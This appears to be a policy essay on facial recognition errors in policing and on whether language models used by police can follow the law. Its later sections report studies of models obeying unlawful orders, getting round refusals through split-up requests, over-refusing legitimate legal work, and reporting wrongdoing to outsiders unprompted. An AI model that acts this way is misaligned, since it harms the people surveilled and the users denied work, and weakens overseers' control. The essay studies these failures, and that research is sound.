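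The same thing happened in Louisiana, where the Jefferson Parish sheriff's office obtained warrants for Randal Quran Reid over a theft, and police in Georgia arrested him in November 2022. The office also obtained warrants for two other people over the same theft, but later withdrew them. According to Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest in US linked to facial recognition error*, none of the affidavits mentioned facial recognition, and the same judge signed all the warrants on the word of "a credible source". Reid's lawyer got him released by pointing out physical differences between him and the man in the surveillance video, which anyone at the sheriff's office could have noticed.

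### The known wrongful arrests

Nobody keeps an official count of wrongful arrests caused by false facial recognition matches. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Georgia's *More than a dozen wrongful arrests due to police reliance* lists at least fourteen people, including Kimberlee Williams, whom American police are publicly known to have arrested because of a false match. By June 2026 the ACLU had counted at least fifteen, according to Recording Law's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Facial Recognition Arrest* (2026).

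The real number is probably much higher. The Legal Aid Society, which defends New Yorkers who can't afford a lawyer, says it has seen seven such arrests in five years, according to The Chief's *NYPD facial recognition practices face new scrutiny in watchdog report*. A defendant may never learn that the case began with a face search, and many people plead guilty to minor charges before anyone looks into it.

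The Washington Post published the most useful investigation of how officers treat matches in January 2025. Its reporters obtained detailed records from 23 police departments and found that 15 of them, in 12 states, had arrested people after a software match without any independent evidence linking them to the crime. They also found that in most of the eight wrongful arrests known at the time, police had skipped a basic step such as checking an alibi or comparing the suspect's height and build.

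Later cases fit the pattern. In August 2024 police arrested Robert Dillon at his Florida home on suspicion of trying to lure a 12-year-old girl in Jacksonville Beach, some 300 miles away. Biometric Update's *Florida man's facial recognition match not probable cause for wrongful arrest* (2025) reports that the software had returned a "93 percent match". His lawyers at the ACLU of Florida say a search of number-plate records had found no trace of his car near the restaurant where the incident happened. ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* (2026) accuses the police of concealing evidence that would have cleared him. The court has not ruled on these allegations, but if they are right, the police had that evidence before the arrest and human review still failed to prevent it.

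New York police arrested Trevis Williams in April 2025 over a public lewdness incident. The man they wanted was 5 feet 6 inches tall, and Williams is 6 feet 2. He spent two days in custody. His lawyer told The Chief that prosecutors continued the case even after the defence gave them evidence that he had been nowhere near the scene.

The officer who arrested Jason Killinger in Reno, Nevada, later took full responsibility. He testified in January 2026 that an arrest based on facial recognition required corroboration and that there was none, according to the complaint quoted in Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police*. A Tennessee woman who spent about six months in jail is suing over an investigation in Fargo, North Dakota, in which she says police had no evidence except a match (McConvey, 2026, *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee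 woman*). In Florida, Jacksonville officers wrongly arrested a 38-year-old man. The case cost him $45,000, and a court kept him apart from his daughter (Payne, 2026, *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom*).

Fifteen or even a hundred wrongful arrests would be few compared with the number of searches, since New York police alone ran about 26,000 in 2025. Mistaken eyewitnesses also send innocent people to jail. But police rarely record which searches led to an arrest and how each case ended, so nobody knows whether there is one wrongful arrest per thousand searches or per hundred thousand. The cases do show that a written policy is not enough to prevent wrongful arrests.

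### Officers who skip the check

New York's police department has one of the more demanding rules. A second member of the team must look at each match, and a supervisor must approve it before detectives see it. On 17 November 2026 the city's Department of Investigation published a review of the policy, which found that the police largely comply with the law requiring them to publish how they use surveillance technology, but that there are gaps in training, oversight and record-keeping. About a third of the Intelligence Division's searches had not been reviewed by a supervisor, according to *Biometrics* (2026), an article by CaraComp, a company that sells face-comparison software.

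Officers can also get around a rule by searching other photographs. New York's policy generally limits detectives to the police department's own photographs. In an August 2025 letter, the Legal Aid Society (2025) complained that detectives had sometimes searched others. In July 2025, the news site The City reported that a fire marshal had searched for the police using Clearview AI, which matches faces against billions of pictures from the internet. The search identified a student whom police suspected of throwing a rock at a pro-Palestinian protest at Columbia University.

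A stricter rule may work better if it removes the detective's discretion. Detroit paid $300,000 to a man its officers had wrongly accused of shoplifting. Its police no longer arrest people solely because of a face match, and they no longer make arrests based on photo line-ups from a face search, Insurance Journal (2025) reports. A New Jersey legislative committee has advanced a bill to limit the use of face matches in arrest warrants.

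Detroit's line-up rule may be the more important of the two. In 2023 the city's police arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for a carjacking. Software had matched her old police photo to video from a petrol station, and the victim then picked her out of a line-up. Woodruff sued, but a federal judge ruled against her in August 2025 because her lawyer had not shown that the officer lacked probable cause, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Dismisses Lawsuit Against Detroit Officer in Facial Recognition Arrest* (2025).

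The victim's choice of Woodruff was weaker corroboration than it looked, though Osorio's case lacked even that. The software had searched a large collection of photos for the woman who most resembled the one in the video, and the police then asked the victim whether that woman resembled the carjacker. A witness who says yes may only be confirming that the software found a lookalike. Independent evidence has to come from something other than the suspect's face, such as phone records, fingerprints or a receipt.

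A system aligned to the law could enforce some of these rules without relying on the detective. For example, it could refuse to put a face-search result into a line-up, or attach a description of the search to every warrant application it helps draft. An officer could still copy the name onto a blank form, but he would have to do it deliberately.

### How well people check a match

Even an officer who follows the rule has a difficult job. Suppose the software wrongly matches one in every ten million pairs of strangers. A search of 20 million photos would then return about two strangers as matches, whether or not the suspect is in the database. The officer would have to tell the suspect apart from the closest lookalikes among those 20 million photos, often using a blurred picture from a shop camera.

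White, Dunn, Schmid and Kemp (2015) tested how well people check the software's matches in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*. They gave people a photo and eight candidates chosen by the kind of software that passport offices use, and asked them to pick out the same person or say that nobody matched. Students got about half the answers wrong, and passport officers who did this task as part of their job did no better. Specialist examiners with long training beat both groups by about 20 percentage points but still made many mistakes.

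Seeing the computer's result first also influences reviewers. In *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition* (2020), Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin asked several hundred volunteers to judge how similar two faces were. Some first saw a label saying that a computer or another person had judged the faces to be a match or not. The labels shifted the volunteers' judgements towards the answer given, and it made no difference whether that answer was attributed to a person or a computer. The volunteers could still tell faces apart as well as before, but a label saying the faces matched made them more willing to call a doubtful pair a match. Telling officers to pay attention is unlikely to correct this.

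Carragher and Hancock (2023) gave volunteers advice from a simulated facial recognition system that was nearly always right. The advice improved their accuracy, but they still did worse than the system alone. They failed to catch many of its rare mistakes and overruled some of its correct answers. A police force that adds a human reviewer may therefore reject correct matches and still accept some of the wrong ones.

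Phillips and colleagues (2018) found that combining the separate judgements of one forensic face examiner and the best algorithm was more accurate than combining those of two examiners. The examiners had months to compare the pictures and reached their own conclusions before anyone combined the scores. An officer who sees "93 percent match" above a photo has much less time and sees the algorithm's score before reaching a conclusion.

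All these experiments used volunteers or professionals who knew they were in a study and whose decisions could not send anyone to jail. Real officers might be more careful because more is at stake, or less careful because they want to close the case. The wrongful arrests suggest that officers' checks often resemble those in the laboratory. According to a letter from the ACLU (2026), a bank investigator received Kimberlee Williams's name from an alert based on facial recognition and compared her arrest photos with stills from the bank's cameras. He repeated the software's mistake, reporting that the comparison "resulted in the identification of Williams".

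### Accuracy for different groups

In *Face Recognition Vendor Test Part 3* (2019), the largest study of whether face matching works equally well for everyone, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran 189 algorithms on more than 18 million photos. When an algorithm compared two photos, it often produced false matches 10 to 100 times as frequently for some groups as for others. In American police photos, false match rates were highest for Native Americans and also high for Black and Asian people.

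Results were more mixed for searches of a whole database. Black women tended to have the most false matches, but some of the most accurate algorithms showed almost no difference between groups. NIST now tests algorithms continuously and publishes results for each one, so a police force can check the product it plans to buy instead of relying on an industry average, which is of little use for judging a single product.

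Britain's National Physical Laboratory tested the software behind retrospective searches of the national police database, with results that the Home Office published in December 2025. The laboratory counted how often a search returned a false match when the right person was not in the database. At the lower of the settings it tested, the rates were:

| Person in the search photo | Searches with a false match |
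|---|---|
| White | 0.04% |
| Asian | 4.0% |
| Black | 5.5% |
| Black men | 0.4% |
| Black women | 9.9% |

A Black woman was therefore about 250 times as likely as a white person to have her photo matched to a stranger's. Police chiefs tried to reduce this bias by raising the threshold, but forces then complained of losing leads. The Home Office has bought a replacement algorithm and says testers found no statistically significant bias in it at the right settings.

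Human review is supposed to catch these extra errors, but it may be least reliable where the errors are most common. Psychologists have known for decades that people are worse at telling apart faces from ethnic groups other than their own. In early 2026 British police arrested Alvi Choudhury, a software engineer in Southampton, for a burglary about 100 miles away in Milton Keynes, after a retrospective search matched him to another man of South Asian heritage. Thames Valley Police told the Guardian that the arrest followed the officers' own visual assessment.

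Live systems have done better in tests. In 2023 the National Physical Laboratory reported on the software that the London and South Wales forces used on the street. At a threshold of 0.6 and with 10,000 people on the watchlist, it detected 89 per cent of the volunteers it was meant to find and gave a false alert for about one passer-by in 6,000. The laboratory found no statistically significant difference between ethnic groups at that setting, but at lower thresholds the system produced more false alerts for Black people. Pete Fussey, a criminologist who evaluated earlier London trials, objected that the higher setting produced too few false alerts to show that the system was fair.

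### When most alerts are wrong

A system that rarely makes mistakes can still produce mostly false alerts, because so few passers-by are on the watchlist. Suppose 10,000 people walk past a camera and 5 of them are wanted. The system detects 90 per cent of the wanted people and gives a false alert for 0.1 per cent of everyone else:

True alerts: 5 × 0.9 = 4.5

False alerts: 9,995 × 0.001 ≈ 10

Share of alerts that are right: 4.5 / (4.5 + 10) = 31 per cent

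The supplier could truthfully advertise that the system correctly ignores 99.9 per cent of innocent passers-by, but an officer who stopped everyone it flagged would be wrong more than twice as often as right. If the false-alert rate falls to 0.01 per cent, there is only one false alert and 82 per cent of alerts are correct.

The general formula, where w is the share of passers-by on the watchlist, d is the detection rate and f is the false-alert rate, is:

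share right = wd / (wd + (1 − w)f)

The police control every term. They set f through the threshold, although a stricter threshold also lowers d. They set w by deciding where to put the camera and whom to look for.

Human review should further raise the share of correct alerts. If officers at the camera screen rejected four out of five false alerts and kept all the true ones, 69 per cent of the remaining alerts in the first example would be right. Fussey and Murray observed this kind of review in six London trials in 2018 and 2019. The system produced 42 alerts, and officers at the screen rejected 16 of them. Of the remaining 26 people, their colleagues lost four in the crowd and stopped 22. Only 8 of those 22 were the person on the watchlist, so officers had looked at the pictures and accepted a false match 14 times.

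### Live facial recognition in Britain

The results have since improved greatly. The figures below come from South Wales Police, Fussey and Murray, and the Metropolitan Police's annual report on live facial recognition.

| Deployment | Alerts | Confirmed correct | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiff, Champions League final, 2017 | 2,470 | 173 | 7% |
| London, six trials, 2018–19 | 42 | 8 | 19% |
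| London, year to September 2025 | 2,077 | 2,067 | 99.5% |

In that last year the Metropolitan Police used the cameras 203 times and scanned about 3.1 million faces. The ten false alerts are about one in 315,000 faces, far better than even the more favourable rate in the worked example. Better software, stricter thresholds and clearer watchlist photos probably all contributed. South Wales Police had blamed its poor results in Cardiff partly on low-quality pictures from other organisations.

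The alerts led to 962 arrests. In one of the best-known cases, in January 2025, cameras in south London picked out David Cheneler, a registered sex offender, walking with a six-year-old girl. A court had banned him from being alone with young children, and he later went to prison for breaching the order. Police might not have discovered the breach without the cameras.

Arrests are an incomplete measure of the benefit. Police would have caught some of the wanted people anyway, at home or at a later stop, and the figures don't account for what else the officers beside the van could have done with their time. The record of errors is more persuasive, because the police had no obvious reason to want false alerts. But it omits the wanted people whom the cameras missed, because a miss produces no alert.

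Eight of the ten people whom the system misidentified were Black. The Metropolitan Police said the imbalance was not statistically significant, but that depends on the ethnic mix of the people who walked past the cameras. If half of them were Black, at least eight of the ten errors would involve Black people by chance about 5 per cent of the time. If 30 per cent were Black, this would happen less than 0.2 per cent of the time. To check its claim, the force would need to estimate the ethnic mix of the crowds. It would need many more than ten errors to measure precisely any difference in error rates between ethnic groups.

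Live alerts are also easier to correct than retrospective matches. The officer meets the person within about a minute and can ask for a name, so most mistakes are resolved on the street. Shaun Thompson's stop near London Bridge was a bad case and lasted half an hour, partly because the officers kept trusting the match while he was telling them who he was. Osorio and Dillon had no chance to correct the mistake on the spot, because police already had a warrant when they came for them. The worst known harm to misidentified people has come from retrospective searches using a single photo, although live facial recognition can look more dangerous because it scans so many faces.

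Human review can't help someone like Nikolay Glukhin, whom the Russian police identified correctly, because the reviewer would confirm the match.

British law has mostly left these choices to the police. The Court of Appeal required clearer rules in *Bridges*, and the High Court accepted London's rewritten policy in April 2026. The government plans new legislation, but without waiting for it, announced in January 2026 that the number of vans with live facial recognition cameras would rise from 10 to 50, so that every force in England and Wales could use them. By November, Merseyside Police were preparing to use the technology in Liverpool with Home Office money, and London's police had begun a trial of face matching on 100 officers' phones, according to Crow's Nest's *A federal judge in Kentucky denied immunity…* (2026).

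The London results may not carry over to facial recognition on officers' phones. A van has a fixed watchlist, a supervisor and a sign in the street, while an officer with a phone chooses whom to scan. If the officer already suspects the person, more of the matches should be right. But the phone may also search a much larger collection of photos than a van's watchlist, which makes a false match with a lookalike more likely.

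### Face scanning by US immigration officers

US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) already works this way. Its app, Mobile Fortify, lets an officer point a phone at someone's face and search government photos, including those that border officers take of travellers. 404 Media revealed the app in June 2025 and reported that it could search about 200 million images. According to a government document 404 Media later obtained, people could not refuse a scan, and the photos would be kept for 15 years, even if the person was a US citizen. Illinois and Chicago sued the federal government in January 2026, alleging that officers had used the app more than 100,000 times.

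American police forces at least call a match a lead. Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee, said ICE officials had told the committee that a match was a "definitive" determination of someone's status, and that an officer could disregard a birth certificate if the app indicated that the person was not a citizen. If so, the person stopped had to disprove the match with documents that the officer was free to ignore, whereas officers would usually be expected to test a match against other evidence.

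The Department of Homeland Security has said that the app is lawful and uses a high matching threshold. A high threshold should reduce false matches but can't eliminate them in a collection of this size. 404 Media reported on an Oregon case in which an agent testified to scanning a detained woman twice. The app returned two different names, both wrong. After the second scan, the officers should at least have realized that the first result was unreliable.

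The app is a clear example of a system that follows its agency, because it gives officers the fast answer ICE wanted. No federal statute specifically regulates police face searches, so a version that followed the law might have behaved much the same way. Congress could require officers to accept a passport or birth certificate over a match unless they had evidence that the document was forged. The software could then display that rule next to the matched name.

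### Evidence that would settle the question

Police forces could measure their reviewers' accuracy without waiting for a lawsuit. An outside inspector would add test cases to the ordinary queue without telling reviewers which cases were tests. Each test would pair a photo of a volunteer who is not in the database with the closest lookalikes the software can find. If reviewers accepted none of 300 lookalikes, the inspector could be about 95 per cent confident that their true error rate was below 1 per cent. If they accepted 30, the rate would be roughly 7 to 14 per cent, and the force could no longer treat a reviewed match as much more than a guess. The inspector should also vary whether reviewers see a similarity score, and report results by ethnicity and sex.

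Live cameras need a similar test in the street. Volunteers added to the watchlist would walk past at random times so that the force could learn how many wanted people it misses. Volunteers who closely resemble someone on the list would also walk past at random times.

To learn whether legal rules work, researchers would need a record of every search, including what the software returned, who reviewed it, what other evidence the police had and how the case ended. A state could then phase in a rule like Detroit's county by county, in random order, and researchers could compare counties that had the rule with those still waiting for it. They would count arrests of people whom police later cleared. They would also count crimes solved, because a rule that prevented wrongful arrests by stopping most investigations would serve victims badly. Wrongful arrests are rare, so a single state might need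 several years to collect enough cases. The count would be complete only if defence lawyers learned of every face search.

Legislators would have good reason to rely on such rules if wrongful arrests fell and detectives still solved about as many crimes. If officers kept arresting people on a match alone, as Kilmer allegedly did, the limit would have to be built into the software or the warrant form, where a detective in a hurry couldn't overlook it.

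## Can a language model hold to any of these targets?

A rule built into police software works only if the software can apply it, and language models are less predictable than a standard warrant form. Jain, Calacci and Wilson (2024), in *As an AI Language Model, "Yes I Would Recommend Calling the Police"*, ran one of the first tests on real footage. They showed GPT-4, Gemini 1.0 and Claude 3 Sonnet frames from 928 videos that Americans had shared from Amazon Ring home cameras in 2019. In separate prompts, they asked whether a crime was happening and whether someone should call the police. Human viewers had judged that 39 per cent of the videos showed a theft or a break-in.

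The models' answers were inconsistent. Gemini never said that a crime was happening, but it recommended calling the police 46 per cent of the time. When a video showed no crime, Claude still recommended calling the police 43 per cent of the time. In neighbourhoods where most residents were not white, Claude gave that advice for 45.4 per cent of videos with a crime and 45.1 per cent of those without one, so its advice was useless for telling the two apart. GPT-4 refused to answer the question about the police in four out of five runs.

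The developers have since replaced all three models, so these figures are out of date. But a model with the same kind of inconsistency would fail to meet any of the five targets. A model that would send officers to a house where it identifies no crime isn't following the law or any policy a police force would write down.

### What the model can't see

Suppose the analyst who wants the protest list tells the model that a judge has signed a warrant. Unless the police force has connected the model to the court's records, it has to decide how much to trust an unverified claim of authority.

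Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, tested how twelve models respond to authority in a company by setting them up as purchasing assistants with a legal rule to follow. Demands from a manager, financial incentives and pressure from other employees all led to large failures of compliance across the twelve. Telling a model the penalty for breaking the rule could make compliance worse, because the model then weighed the fine against the benefit. A police force that wrote "unlawful searches may cost the department $50,000" into a model's instructions might therefore get more unlawful searches.

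The model may also be given only part of the task. One engineer might ask it to speed up a program that matches phone locations to home addresses, and another might ask for code that sorts a table by risk score. Each request is routine, but together they produce the protest list. Programmers normally divide large projects this way, so this can happen without anyone hiding anything.

In March 2026, for *The Dictatorship Eval*, Hall gave five models 138 requests to help a government or company gain undue control over people. When the requests were direct, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 resisted all of them and Gemini 3.1 Pro resisted most, while Grok 4 complied with half and DeepSeek V3.2 with nearly 80 per cent. GPT-5.4, for example, refused to build a system that would disrupt protests and identify the organisers from their faces.

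But when Hall asked for small changes to existing programs with a repressive purpose, all five models complied almost every time. GPT-5.4 fixed a bug in a social credit database without questioning what it was for. The models failed even though the code they were given made its purpose obvious. Other AI models graded the answers, and Hall had not yet compared their grades with human ones.

Even a model given the whole task depends on the analyst for the facts. If he writes that some of the marchers set fire to a shop, a search for phones near the shop might be lawful. But if he invented the fire, the model would be applying the law correctly to a false story. A human colleague would probably know whether there had been a fire, but the model could find out only by checking the fire service's log, if it had access.

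### Orders to break the law

Some models reliably refuse blatantly criminal orders. In *I must delete the evidence* (2026), a chief executive tells an AI agent to delete evidence of fraud and violent crime, much as a police chief might order one to delete footage of a beating. Each model received the order ten times. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4, o3 and GPT-5.2 always refused. Grok 4 and Kimi K2 Thinking each obeyed five times, DeepSeek V3.2 and Gemini 3 Pro nine times each, and GLM 4.7 every time. Ten runs is a small sample, though. A model that obeys a quarter of the time has about a 6 per cent chance of refusing all ten orders.

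An order is harder to recognise as unlawful when an official gives a respectable reason for it. One question in *ABench* (2026), a test based partly on Chinese law, casts the model as a police captain in charge of anti-terrorism intelligence. A governor wants people in border counties to pass a security check before they can vote, and asks the captain to argue for it. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 100, Doubao 1.6 scored 81 and MiniMax scored 57. The other models all scored zero, mostly because they failed to recognise that the plan violated the constitutional right to vote. These results come from a single question, and writing an argument for the checks is less serious than carrying them out.

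A model given the relevant statute by a police force may still break the law. The Aithos Foundation tested the effect of legal guidance in *Frontier agents don't comply with standards, even when instructed to* (2026), using simulated European businesses where models could send emails and edit customer records. Each of the ten scenarios included an instruction to do something that would break EU law, such as collecting details of customers' lifestyles for advertisers. Without legal guidance, the models stayed within the law in 31 per cent of runs on average. Aithos then told them which country they were in, ordered them to obey EU law, and supplied the text of the law with examples of the breaches it was testing. Average compliance rose to 44 per cent, and the best model reached about 70 per cent.

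A commenter objected that the models had received two contradictory instructions and often followed the more specific one, rather than breaking the law on their own initiative. That is a fair criticism of the title, but police forces would often create the same conflict. Their lawyers would write the standing instruction to obey the law, and months later an analyst would ask for something illegal.

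Aithos also checked how often models did things that their own developers' usage policies forbid. The rate ranged from 2 per cent of runs for Claude Opus 4.8 to 79 per cent for Grok 4.3, and 9 of the 16 models broke the rules in most runs. AI judges decided which runs broke the policies, without a lawyer's review, and the policies are often vague. Still, the result for Opus 4.8 suggests that a developer can get a model to follow a set of rules fairly reliably, at least in scenarios like these. The police force's own instructions seem much less effective, so a force that wants a model that follows the law probably needs a developer to train one.

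Surveillance requests that don't mention a sinister purpose are a weak point for language models. For *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?*, Hussain and Vincent (2026) sent 55 plainly worded requests to the public version of ChatGPT between March and May 2026, and got substantive help with 33 of them (60 per cent). One request was for the specifications of a hidden network of microphones in a block of flats. Others could have been ordinary technical work, such as running facial recognition across several cameras. They chose the requests to explore what ChatGPT would produce, so the 60 per cent is not an estimate of how often it helps with surveillance in general.

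GPT-5.4 resisted all of Hall's direct requests around the same time. The most likely explanation is that many of Hall's requests stated a repressive purpose, while many of Hussain and Vincent's described only the equipment. The protest list is closer to Hussain and Vincent's requests, because the analyst asks for names and a ranking without saying he wants to suppress dissent.

Newer models may do better. Free Systems, the newsletter in which Hall published the test, reports that Anthropic now uses the test to train and evaluate its models, and that Claude Opus 4.8 improved on earlier versions. But training on a test makes it less useful as a test, so Hall wants future scenarios kept secret. The newsletter also warns that a powerful official or the head of an AI company will always find a way around safeguards built into the model.

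### Refusing legitimate work

A model that refused every police request would never break the law, but it would be useless to the police. Detectives need help with documents about rape, murder and child abuse, subjects that developers train models to be careful about. A model may treat their work as a threat, as Claude did when it refused prompts from public-health staff in 2025.

Kucherenko, Brouchoud and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More*, tested four small models that an office can run on its own computers to keep confidential files in-house. They split the facts of 200 Swiss criminal judgments into 1,652 paragraphs and asked the models to extract the key information. Llama 3.1 8B refused 19 per cent of the paragraphs in English. It refused 69 per cent when they began the prompt by introducing the user as legal counsel at a national supreme court. Gemma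 4 and Qwen 3 refused almost nothing with or without this introduction.

Llama reacted in the opposite way to the models Okamoto and colleagues tested, which became more obedient when a manager made demands. In both experiments, the model changed its behaviour because of a claim it could not check. Over-refusal is avoidable, since two models of similar size in the Swiss experiment hardly ever refused. Anthropic reported in July 2026 that Claude Opus 5, a larger model, had one of the lowest rates of refusing harmless requests of any recent model, though a police force would still need to test it on police files.

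Refusals can also favour whoever makes the rules. *Blind Refusal* (Pattison, Manuali and Lazar, 2026) tested whether models would help people get round rules that were unjust, absurd or imposed by an illegitimate authority, or that had justified exceptions. The models refused 75.4 per cent of the time. In most cases they discussed why the rule might not deserve obedience, but this usually made no difference to the answer. A Hungarian who asked how to attend a banned Pride march without the police identifying her might therefore get a refusal. The experiment did not test whether the same model would help the police identify her. But a model that can recognise an unjust rule and still defers to it is poorly suited to protecting people's rights against bad laws.

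### Race, religion and neighbourhood

In the home-camera experiment, GPT-4 and Gemini were less likely to recommend calling the police for videos from neighbourhoods with more white residents, although nobody told the models where the videos came from. Jain and colleagues found this after accounting for what the person in the video was doing, the time of day and other factors. The person's skin tone had little effect. The researchers suspect that developers had worked hard on skin-tone bias but had not thought to look for bias linked to neighbourhoods.

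In *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch*, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran a more tightly controlled test on newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek V3.2. They wrote two versions of each of 15 emergency calls, identical except for one detail, such as whether the caller mentioned that a man wore a turban or was Black. Eleven models rated how urgently the police should respond, from 1 to 5, producing 19,800 ratings in English and Mandarin.

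When the caller described violence in progress, the extra detail hardly mattered, shifting the average rating by 0.015 of a level. In the other calls it shifted the rating by an average of 0.207. The direction varied:

- A man left a backpack at an underground station and walked away. Signs that he was Muslim raised the rating by 0.39 in English.
- A man with a backpack stood near a monument for half an hour. The same kind of detail lowered the average rating, and it lowered Claude Sonnet 4.6's by 1.67.
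- A man followed the caller home at night. Describing him as Black lowered the rating by 0.22 in English.

Lower ratings aren't necessarily safer. They may spare an innocent man a visit from armed officers, but a caller who really is being followed by a Black man would wait longer for help. Developers may have overcorrected for a well-known stereotype, though the experiment can't show why the ratings fell.

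The prompt told the models to base the rating only on the incident, but the details still influenced them, most strongly where the facts left the most room for judgement. The protest list leaves even more room, because the analyst wants several thousand people ranked by their likelihood of offending and has no evidence that any of them did anything. Without such evidence, a model might rank them by name, clothing or home address.

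### AI-drafted police reports

Axon's Draft One writes police reports from body-camera audio, and the officer then corrects the draft. *No Man's Hand* (Adams and colleagues, 2024) describes a randomised trial with 85 patrol officers and 755 reports, in which AI assistance made no significant difference to how long the reports took.

Other evidence supports this. Police in Anchorage, Alaska, dropped Draft One after a three-month trial because reading and checking the drafts used up much of the time saved on writing them, according to the digital rights group EFF. A 2025 study of a different tool, included in an ACLU summary of the research, found that it added 18.5 minutes per incident. Proof News' *Can AI Replace Cops' Work?* reports Axon's reply that Draft One had saved officers 2.2 million minutes across 100,000 reports in its first year. That is 22 minutes per report, but Axon based its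 figure on agencies' experiences, and officers using Draft One felt more efficient even when researchers found no time saving.

The drafts may read better. In *Auto-Drafting Police Reports from Noisy ASR Outputs* (2025), experts compared 113 pairs of reports without knowing which ones officers had written with another drafting system. The assisted reports scored higher for terminology (4.20 against 3.97) and coherence (4.05 against 3.75). On the other measures, the scores differed by at most 0.13.

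A well-written report can still be wrong about what happened. *From Weapons to Events* (Mustafa and Husain, 2026) compared the output of four experimental systems with 27 body-camera recordings from 16 British police forces. Unlike Draft One, these systems analyse the picture as well as the sound. For the system that did best overall, 13.6 per cent of the events it described had no support in the recording. It also attributed 27.7 per cent of remarks to the wrong speaker, an error that could turn an officer's "you hit him, didn't you" into a suspect's confession. Most of the footage came from news outlets and showed unusually serious incidents, so the systems might do better on routine stops.

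The officer is supposed to correct such mistakes, but people who check face matches often accept the software's errors, and a fluent report gives an officer less reason to be suspicious. *Responsible AI in criminal justice* (2026) warns that a reviewer might not notice a wrong pronoun in a witness statement, and that a court may suspect the police influenced a witness's account if the officer and witness go through many drafts with the software. Forces buy these tools mainly to save time, but a trial of the software that measures only time saved can't show whether the reports are accurate enough for a court to trust, and accuracy is what a defendant mainly needs.

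### Refuse, log or report

When a model suspects that an order is unlawful, it could refuse, comply and log the order for an overseer, or report it to someone outside the agency. Each response has a different cost when the suspicion is wrong. Suppose a country's police send a model a million requests a year, of which 100 are unlawful. The model recognises 90 of those and wrongly suspects 1 per cent of the lawful ones:

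Correct suspicions: 100 × 0.9 = 90

False suspicions: 999,900 × 0.01 ≈ 10,000

Share correct: 90 / 10,090 ≈ 0.9 per cent

If the model refuses, the police lose time on about 10,000 lawful requests. If it logs them for oversight, reviewing each for half an hour takes about 5,000 hours, roughly the work of three full-time employees. If it reports them outside the agency, it makes about 10,000 false accusations.

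**Refusing** is the only one of the three that prevents the protest list from being made. It protects the marchers even if the police chief, the overseer and the analyst all want the list. The tests suggest that some models can refuse blatant orders. But a mistaken refusal could delay the search for an abducted child, and an analyst who gets a refusal may use another tool, so nobody learns that he tried. Hall also sets out the broader objection that the same request can be ordinary administration or repression, depending on context the model can't see. On that view, refusing everything that might be misused would make the model useless for most legitimate work.

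**Complying and logging** leaves the decision with a person who can telephone the court to ask about the warrant. An overseer with the full log can also see that Monday's location search, Tuesday's address matching and Wednesday's ranking are parts of one project, which the model may have missed. But by Thursday the police have the list, and even if it is deleted, officers may still have copies or remember who was on it. Logging also achieves little if the overseer works for the chief who wanted the list or never reads the entries. A force could reduce the damage by having the model hold its results until the overseer approves them, except when someone's life is in danger.

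**Reporting outside the agency** makes most sense when everyone inside it is complicit. A message from the model might be the only way a judge or journalist would find out about a secret list. Some models have reported wrongdoing to outsiders in tests. Theo Browne's 2025 test, SnitchBench, gave models evidence of wrongdoing and the means to contact people. Willison (2025), in *Recreating Theo's SnitchBench with LLM*, reports that in one scenario, which told the model to act boldly, the government received a message 77.8 per cent of the time. The scenarios contained real evidence of wrongdoing, so this figure doesn't show how often a model would accuse someone innocent.

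The risk of false accusations is the main reason not to let the model report suspected misconduct. An officer tracking a colleague's phone might be a stalker or might be investigating corruption, and the model may see only the phone number. A wrong report could ruin an innocent officer's career, expose an informant or warn a suspect. Someone could also feed the model fabricated documents to get a rival investigated. A human whistleblower can ask around before going to the press, and investigators can later question her about what she saw.

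A legislature could get much of the benefit without letting the model choose whom to contact, by requiring certain log entries, such as any search for people at a protest, to go automatically to an inspector outside the agency. The inspector would treat an entry as a reason to look into the search, without assuming that the officer did anything wrong. This would do nothing in a country whose government controls the inspector, where protesters would be protected only if the model refused to run the search.

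### Testing a police model

Kolt and colleagues want researchers to measure whether AI systems uphold the law, as well as whether they can answer questions about it. For police models, lawyers could write pairs of requests that differ in one decisive fact, such as whether a judge has approved the search. A model would pass only if it refused the unlawful request in each pair and carried out the lawful one. Court judgments would be a good source for these requests. *Large Language Models' Complicit Responses to Illicit Instructions across Socio-Legal Contexts* (2025) has already built unlawful requests from Chinese and American cases.

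The testers would run each pair with the task sent whole and in pieces, with and without access to court records, and with the names and neighbourhoods changed. They would keep the requests secret, so that developers couldn't train on them, and use the version of the model that the police have. Developers' own tests don't replace these tests. Anthropic updated its tracking and surveillance tests for Claude Sonnet 5 in June 2026, but those tests relate to the company's usage policy, which is not the same as the law in a particular city.

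A large force could compare refusing with logging by randomly assigning its units to a model that refuses suspect orders, one that carries them out but holds the results for approval, or one that complies and logs them. Inspectors would secretly submit unlawful requests and count how many produced a list and how many log entries the overseer acted on. They would also measure how much the model delayed the response to real emergencies. Having the model report to outsiders is too risky to try on live cases, but researchers could run it on the records of old investigations that courts have since ruled on and count how many innocent officers it would have accused.

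For police reports, a trial would compare finished reports with the recordings. Researchers would insert errors into some drafts and measure how many the officers corrected before signing. The researchers would fix the rest before any report reached a prosecutor.

If a model refused nearly all the unlawful requests and completed nearly all the lawful ones, a legislature could reasonably require police to use it. If it did this only with access to court records, the law would need to require that access too. If it still failed when someone split the task into smaller requests, the safeguard would have to go into the databases, which could block anyone, human or AI, from getting several thousand people's locations without a judge's approval.
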